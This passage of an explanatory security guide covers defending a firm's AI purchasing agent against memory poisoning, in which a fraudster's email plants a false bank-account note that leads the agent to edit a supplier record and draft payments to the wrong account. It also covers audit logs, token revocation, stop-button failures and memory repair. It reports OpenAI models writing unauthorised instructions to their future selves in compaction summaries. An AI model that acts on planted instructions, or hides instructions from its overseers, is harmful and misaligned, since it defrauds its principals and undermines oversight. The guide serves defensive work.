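Some filters reject text that a language model finds improbable, on the theory that attacks read strangely, so they are unlikely to catch a fraudster who writes like a supplier. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, attacks still succeeded 58.6% of the time against the standard version, and correct answers fell to 61.3%. A version that the researchers adapted to their benchmark reduced successful attacks to 30.5% with little loss of correct answers. In Wang and colleagues' test, the strictest setting still let 40% of attacks succeed, and accuracy on ordinary questions was 71%, compared with 86% at the loosest setting.

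A model's internal activity may be a better basis for detecting poisoned content. Pulipaka and colleagues trained simple classifiers on this activity in six models. Given one poisoned and one clean document, the best classifiers ranked the poisoned one as more suspicious 93–99% of the time. The classifiers need access to the model's internals, which a firm that rents its agent doesn't have.

### Using the source of each item

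If the software records provenance with each item, a check can be based on where a claim came from as well as how plausible it sounds. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, a search that favoured reliable sources cut the success rate of split claims from 51.7% to 17.0%, because it was less likely to return all the parts together. It hardly helped against single false items. The search can rank a planted note lower, but may still return it if it is the only note about Halden's account.

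Torres and colleagues considered an item's source when deciding whether to save it. In the strictest version of their defence, AM-Sentry, one model scores each item on seven questions, including whether the source is trustworthy, whether the item could change the agent's behaviour and whether it contradicts other memories. Ordinary code applies thresholds to the scores, and a second model looks for signs that the item has manipulated the first. This cut storage of planted items to an average of 15% with three of the four models. With the fourth, the small Llama 3.1 8B, 77% were still stored, so a firm shouldn't save money on the screening model.

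Source labels help only if the rule for assigning them is sound. If the agent reads Halden's email and writes a note about it, the software might label the note as the agent's own work and trust it more than the email. The agent can also introduce unwanted instructions itself. According to *OpenAI’s models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that models in training had sometimes written unauthorised instructions into compaction summaries, and that the models followed them in some later contexts. A note should therefore get no more trust than the least trusted material in the context when the agent wrote it.

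Dash and colleagues suggest quarantining items from untrusted sources, but did not test this. At the purchasing firm, notes based on supplier mail could go into a separate store that the agent doesn't search when it prepares payments. An item would move to the main store after finance confirmed it. But suppliers provide most of what a purchasing agent needs to learn, so quarantining everything they send would leave it with little useful memory. It would be more practical to quarantine only claims about bank accounts, contacts, prices and approvals, and let the agent freely remember other details, such as that Halden sends its invoices as scanned images.

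### Checking again when the agent remembers

Some planted items will pass any check made when they are saved, so AM-Sentry also has a model review each item that a search returns. The model removes items that are irrelevant to the request, contradict trusted information, contain instructions with no trusted source, or contain outside claims that nobody can verify. Unlike the check at saving, this review can take the current task into account.

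With both the strictest saving policy and the review, attacks succeeded less than 12% of the time on average with the three stronger models and 20% of the time with Llama. The review may have contributed little with the three stronger models. If 15% of planted items got through and the agents acted on the usual 60% of them, the success rate would have been about 9% without the review. The review probably helped more with Llama, where the saving policy had let most of the items through.

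The stricter settings made most models only slightly less useful, lowering their answer accuracy on a simulated working week by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. But Torres and colleagues did not test attackers who knew about AM-Sentry. Given how far Kimi's storage rate rose once attackers adapted to its instructions, 12% is best treated as a lower limit for a determined fraudster.

The firm could also ask a person to confirm notes before the agent saves them, but none of the six studies measured how many planted notes people would catch. Confirming every note would probably tire people as quickly as approving every tool call, so confirmation makes more sense for the few notes that leave quarantine. As with payment approvals, the clerk should see the original sentence and its sender instead of the agent's summary.

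### Keeping memory from authorising actions

The remaining defence is for planted notes that get past all the others. If the policy check on payments relies only on finance's own records, it will hold a payment to the wrong account even when a false note has led the agent to propose it. The six studies did not measure this defence either, but its protection comes from the design of the check and so doesn't depend on how cleverly the fraudster writes.

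Models seem unreliable at rejecting planted statements that are already in their memory. When Claude Opus 4.6 only answered questions from memories that other software had stored, Wang and colleagues' attack succeeded 88% of the time. When the same model also decided what to save, in the Hermes agent, it stored only 20% of the planted statements and the attack succeeded 12% of the time. The two tests differed in other ways too, but the model seems to have been much more likely to reject a stranger's claim than the same claim in its own memory.

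A policy check can't stop bad advice. If someone plants a note that one supplier is the most reliable, the agent may recommend that supplier without making any tool call that a rule could block. For a large order, the purchasing clerk can ask the same question with and without memory, and look for the responsible note if the answers differ. Gao and colleagues used a similar method to trace the cause of wrong answers, and removing the planted items made 89–96% of those answers correct again.

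## Recording, revoking and recovering

In January, Halden Packaging asks why the firm hasn't paid its last two invoices. The payment system shows that both were paid to an account ending in 7745, which Halden never owned. Finance has to find out how this happened, stop the agent from doing it again, and correct anything else that resulted from the same email.

### One payment in the log

The tool call for the second payment looks ordinary, so an investigator also needs a record of what the model had in its context at the time. The log might show this:

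```
Time       8 January, 09:14:22
Run        5127, "deal with the new invoices"
User       clerk-27
Agent      purchasing-agent, software 4.2, instructions 17,
           model (name and version)
Token      number 90c1, payments:draft, expires 10:00
Tool call  draft_payment(Halden Packaging, account ending 7745,
           €6,150, invoice 2291)
Read       email 90417, supplier record 311 (version 9)
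Memory     item 118 (version 1)
Policy     rule set 12: allowed, account matches supplier record
Result     draft 3592 created
Approval   finance-04 released draft 3592 at 15:40
```

The log should contain the token's ID number but never the token itself, because anyone who read the log could then use it. The log should also record the model version, because the vendor may later change the model, and a rerun would then test a different agent.

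Email 90417 is a genuine invoice that doesn't mention a bank account. Memory item 118 contains the claim that Halden has changed banks. Its provenance field lists a run on 2 December and email 88213, the fraudster's covering note. According to the log for that run, the agent also changed supplier record 311 from version 8 to version 9. The policy check on 8 January therefore compared the fraudster's bank account with a record that the agent had already altered, and the two matched.

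The cause was a rule that relied on a record the agent could edit. Finance can fix the rule by comparing accounts with its own list instead. Without the memory item and the record's version number, the investigator would have found only a genuine invoice, a matching account and a proper release.

The agent must not be able to edit the log, and neither should a thief who has its credentials. A common safeguard is to link the entries:

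```
hash(n) = SHA-256(entry n, hash(n−1))
```

Changing one entry then changes every later hash, but someone who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute all the hashes. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, altered their own test logs in 44 ways and recalculated the hashes each time. Their checking program caught all 44, but only because it also looked for events that contradicted each other. A simpler precaution is to copy the latest hash every day to a system that the log's administrators can't change.

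### How many companies can trace an agent

Illumio, which sells software that restricts connections between computer systems, surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets and published the results in October 2026. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that only 49% said they could fully see and audit every action taken by an AI agent. The wording of the question matters a great deal, because *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and systems.

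The survey also found that at 70% of organisations, AI now handles some decisions and actions that needed a person's approval a year earlier. This figure counts any company that dropped approval for even one routine decision, so the common summary that 70% let agents act without sign-off overstates the finding.

If 70% of organisations have delegated such decisions and 51% lack a full audit, between 21% and 51% have both problems.

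Illumio benefits from alarming results, and its broadest figure is loosely defined. It found that 76% had experienced an AI-related security issue "or warning sign", which includes bad recommendations that might have caused harm if followed. More narrowly, 24% said AI had produced or triggered an unauthorised action.

The EMA survey, published with Cequence Security, had a different sponsor and a smaller sample of 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees (Lagonsin, 2026, *Survey finds AI access controls lag behind confidence*). TechInformed reports, in what appear to be results from the same survey, that 46% of respondents could not easily and completely produce a record of one agent's actions over the previous 30 days. The purchasing firm can test in an afternoon whether it can produce such a record.

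### Cutting off access

An administrator first disables the agent at the identity provider, which stops it from getting new tokens there. The administrator then cancels the agent's refresh tokens, including any that outside vendors issued. Access tokens already in use are harder to stop, because a payment system that checks tokens without contacting the authorization server will still accept them after they are cancelled.

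The firm can wait for these tokens to expire, or the payment system can actively reject them by asking the authorization server whether each token is still valid. Suppose the agent has a one-hour token and an administrator shuts it down at 09:25:

| Time | Without active rejection | With active rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The agent gets a token that expires at 10:00 | The same |
| 09:25 | The administrator disables the agent and cancels its tokens | The same |
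| 09:27 | The payment system accepts another draft | The payment system refuses the draft |
| 10:00 | The token expires and the agent can't replace it | The agent has had no access for over half an hour |
| Access after the shutdown | 35 minutes | Up to 1 minute, if the payment system reuses each answer for a minute |

At ten calls a second, that is 21,000 more calls without active rejection and at most 600 with it. Active rejection adds a query to the authorization server and makes the payment system depend on that server being available. The firm might use active rejection only for payments and bank details and rely on five-minute tokens elsewhere.

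Access can be revoked only after someone notices the problem. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey of 600 chief information security officers by the security company Trellix, in which detection and response took an average of 15 hours. In that time the agent's software could renew a one-hour token about 15 times. Removing the last 35 minutes would shorten the total exposure by less than 4%, so faster detection would help far more.

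### Work that continues after a stop

A stop button may not stop everything the agent has started. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source agent frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK. Five of them can pause for a person's approval before an action, but in all five, another action in the same step went ahead during the pause. If the purchasing agent proposed a change of bank details and a draft payment in the same step, the payment system might receive the draft while the clerk was still reading the first request.

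Khan also found that in some frameworks a tool finished its work after the software had reported the run as cancelled or timed out. Both versions of LangGraph could repeat earlier steps when a paused run resumed. The purchasing agent might then draft the same payment twice. The sample rule that an invoice must be unpaid would allow both drafts, because finance wouldn't yet have released the first payment. The payment system can prevent this by accepting each payment reference only once.

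These tests used small programs without a language model, so they show that the faults exist but not how often they matter. When Khan had real models drive the frameworks, an action went ahead despite the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more realistic customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time and the fault didn't appear, although an injected instruction could trigger it reliably. Khan's remedy is to route every action through a gate outside the framework. The gate blocked all the violations in the tests and added about a millisecond per change, but it can't stop an action that bypasses it.

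Work that the agent has passed to other systems needs separate attention. Zhu and Wang list delegated tasks, queued messages, timers and operations that a vendor has already prepared, any of which can outlast the agent's own process. They compared three ways of stopping an action that was already scheduled:

| What the shutdown did | Result |
|---|---|
| Sent a cancellation, which the worker acknowledged | The action went through in both runs |
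| Withdrew the permission, so nobody could issue new work under it | The action went through in the one run |
| Also made the receiving system refuse the old permission | The receiving system refused the action in both runs |

The refusal also held after a restart and against a process with outdated information. Zhu and Wang tested this on one machine with no outside vendors, so the test demonstrates the mechanism but provides little evidence of how real payment systems behave. Their protocol reports "indeterminate" when a system can't confirm that it has stopped. The firm should do the same when a vendor doesn't answer, rather than assume the work has ended.

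Agents further down the chain may also have their own tokens. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an existing design called heartbeat credentials, in which an agent's access lapses unless the agent above it regularly proves it is still running. With a heartbeat every five minutes, the records agent would lose its access about five minutes after the purchasing agent stopped, even if nobody contacted it.

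Shutting down everything below the purchasing agent can stop too much, because the records agent may also work for someone else. Revoking individual delegations avoids this, but the effects of simultaneous revocations have to be calculated together, according to *VERA* (2026). If two clerks have each delegated authority to the records agent, it should keep running when one withdraws that authority but stop when both do. Software that calculated the effect of each withdrawal separately would leave the agent running even when both clerks had withdrawn their authority.

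Scheduled work is easy to forget. If nobody deletes the overnight schedule, it will still trigger every night, and the agent will start running again once someone re-enables it. Payments that finance has released for a future date may not need the agent's token, so finance has to cancel them in the payment system.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes a design for running agents that would record when a revocation happened, how long it took to spread, what the agents completed before it reached them and what exposure remains. If the revocation took longer than a preset limit to spread, a person would take over.

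### Telling other companies

The payment vendor doesn't automatically know that the firm has disabled the agent. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets one company send another a signed message about a security event, and its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines messages such as "session revoked". In the timeline above, the identity provider would notify the payment vendor at 09:25, and the vendor could cancel its own tokens immediately. Such messages are most useful when a vendor's tokens last for many hours.

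The vendor has to support these messages and decides how to respond to them. The firm can check the response by disabling a test agent and timing how long its calls to each application keep working.

Revocation usually follows a decision that something is wrong with the agent or its credentials, but permission can become unsuitable for other reasons. Shajari cites an example from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, in which a procurement agent gets approval for a purchase, the company then lowers the user's spending limit, and the purchase still proceeds under the old approval.

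Shajari's proposal, Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization (ACCA), ties an agent's authority to the evidence that justified it. In simplified form:

```
usable evidence = evidence that is valid
                  and applies to present conditions
authority now   = what the policy allows on that evidence,
                  never more than the limit the owner set
```

Suppose finance lets the purchasing agent draft payments of up to €10,000 after it has handled 300 test invoices correctly. The vendor then replaces the model. The test results are still accurate, but they don't apply to the new model. Under ACCA, the limit might fall to €1,000 until the agent passes the tests again. Each change in authority also raises a counter, much like the permission epoch for surcharges, and the software refuses any action approved under an earlier number.

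Shajari built a prototype for a trading agent. In one test, the agent stayed the same, but the simulated market entered conditions that the agent's evaluation hadn't covered. The agent's order limit fell from $10,000 to $1,000 and it lost permission to trade live, then regained its authority when the market returned to normal. In another test, the software rejected an order approved before such a change, so the order never reached the simulated broker. Changing a dashboard's colour theme didn't affect the agent's authority, as intended.

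These were scripted tests of rules that Shajari had written, in one field and with no outside broker. The system reacts only to changes that someone has connected to the evidence in advance. Under a more tolerant policy, the same loss of evidence left the agent trading live with a $5,000 limit, so ACCA can't replace the firm's own judgement about risk. A firm of 500 people could get much of the benefit by keeping a short list of events that trigger a new test, such as a new model, new instructions or a new connector.

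### Repairing the memory

Disabling the agent leaves the false note in place. Repair starts on 2 December, when the hostile email arrived, and not in January, when finance noticed. The investigator lists every memory item written since then and uses the provenance fields to find those that came from the email, directly or through other items:

```
suspect = {email 88213}
repeat until nothing new turns up:
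    add every item that lists a suspect item as a source
```

The first pass finds item 118. The second might find a December summary that drew on item 118, and the third might find a saved procedure, "use the account in the December summary for Halden". Item 118 and the procedure had no earlier version, so the investigator removes them. The summary also contains correct information about other suppliers, so the agent's software rewrites it from the remaining sources.

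Restoring the whole memory from a backup made on 1 December would be quicker, but the agent would lose five weeks of good notes. A full restore may be the only safe choice if the provenance fields are missing or if the intruder could edit them.

The investigator then searches the log for tool calls that had a suspect item in the context. At 100 invoices a week and five calls per invoice, the agent made about 2,500 calls in those five weeks, and perhaps 30 of them involved Halden. An item in the context didn't necessarily influence the call, so someone has to review all 30. The supplier record is outside the agent's memory, so it has to be corrected separately, or payments will keep going to the wrong account.

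Ding and colleagues count outside commitments as part of what a company must be able to trace, and the firm may be unable to reverse some of them:

| Effect | What the firm can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Changed supplier record | Restore version 8 | Payments made under version 9 |
| Unreleased payment draft | Cancel it | Nothing, if finance catches it in time |
| Released payment | Ask the bank to recall it | The loss, if the money has gone |
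| Email with confidential prices | Ask the recipient to delete it | The recipient's knowledge of the prices |
| Deleted record with no backup | Rebuild it from other documents | Gaps and errors |

### Withdrawn permissions that come back

Restoring a backup can also undo changes the firm wanted to keep. Suppose the firm's approval system fails in August and an administrator restores a copy from June. Finance had withdrawn the 5% freight surcharge in July and raised its counter from 4 to 5. The restore sets the counter back to 4, so the agent's old approval passes the check. Restoring an old list of cancelled tokens or disabled agents can cause the same problem. Personal data that the firm had deleted on request may also return.

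The firm should therefore keep counters and cancellations in a separate store that no routine restore can overwrite. If it has to restore that store as well, a safe rule is:

```
new counter = highest number ever issued + 1
```

This invalidates every earlier approval, including the legitimate ones, so the agent should stay disabled until finance has confirmed the permissions it still wants.

### An inventory of agents

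None of this works for an agent that the firm doesn't know about. Microsoft (2026) recommends a central registry that covers approved agents, agents from outside companies and those that staff have set up without permission. The purchasing agent's entry might be:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | purchasing-agent |
| Owner and deputy | Head of purchasing, finance manager |
| Purpose | Match supplier invoices to orders and draft payments |
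| Access | Supplier mailbox, supplier database, payment drafts, contract folder |
| Credentials | Held in the token vault |
| Schedules | Weeknights at 02:00 |
| Last access review | 15 October |
| Expires | 15 April, unless the owner renews it |

In the EMA survey, 47% of respondents had no reliable inventory. Mascellino reports that the organisations surveyed had paused or ended 30% of their agent projects, and that many of the abandoned agents still had credentials and access to live systems. With an expiry date, an abandoned agent loses its access automatically unless someone renews it. The date shouldn't fall at the end of a month, when stopping the purchasing agent would delay the most payments.

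Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara told Zorz that the business leader who approved an agent's use should be responsible for the outcome, and the security chief for what the agent can access and how quickly someone can stop it. This division is sensible because a head of purchasing, for example, knows whether an agent still needs to edit supplier records, and the security team usually doesn't.

At each access review, the owner can compare the agent's permissions with three months of its log. If the agent has not used the contract folder in that time, the firm can withdraw its access and see whether anyone complains. The owner should check for annual tasks first, because the agent may need some permissions only once a year.

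When the head of purchasing leaves, closing their account doesn't stop an agent that has its own identity. The leaving checklist should therefore include every agent the person owns. For each one, either a new owner reviews its access and takes it over, or the firm retires it.

To retire the agent, an administrator ends its schedules, disables its identity, cancels its tokens and removes its registration from each of the 12 applications. Someone then deletes its memory or transfers the parts that another agent may lawfully use. The identifier and the logs stay on file. No new agent should get the same name, because an investigator could confuse the two agents. The last step is to try the old credentials on all 12 applications and confirm that each one rejects them.
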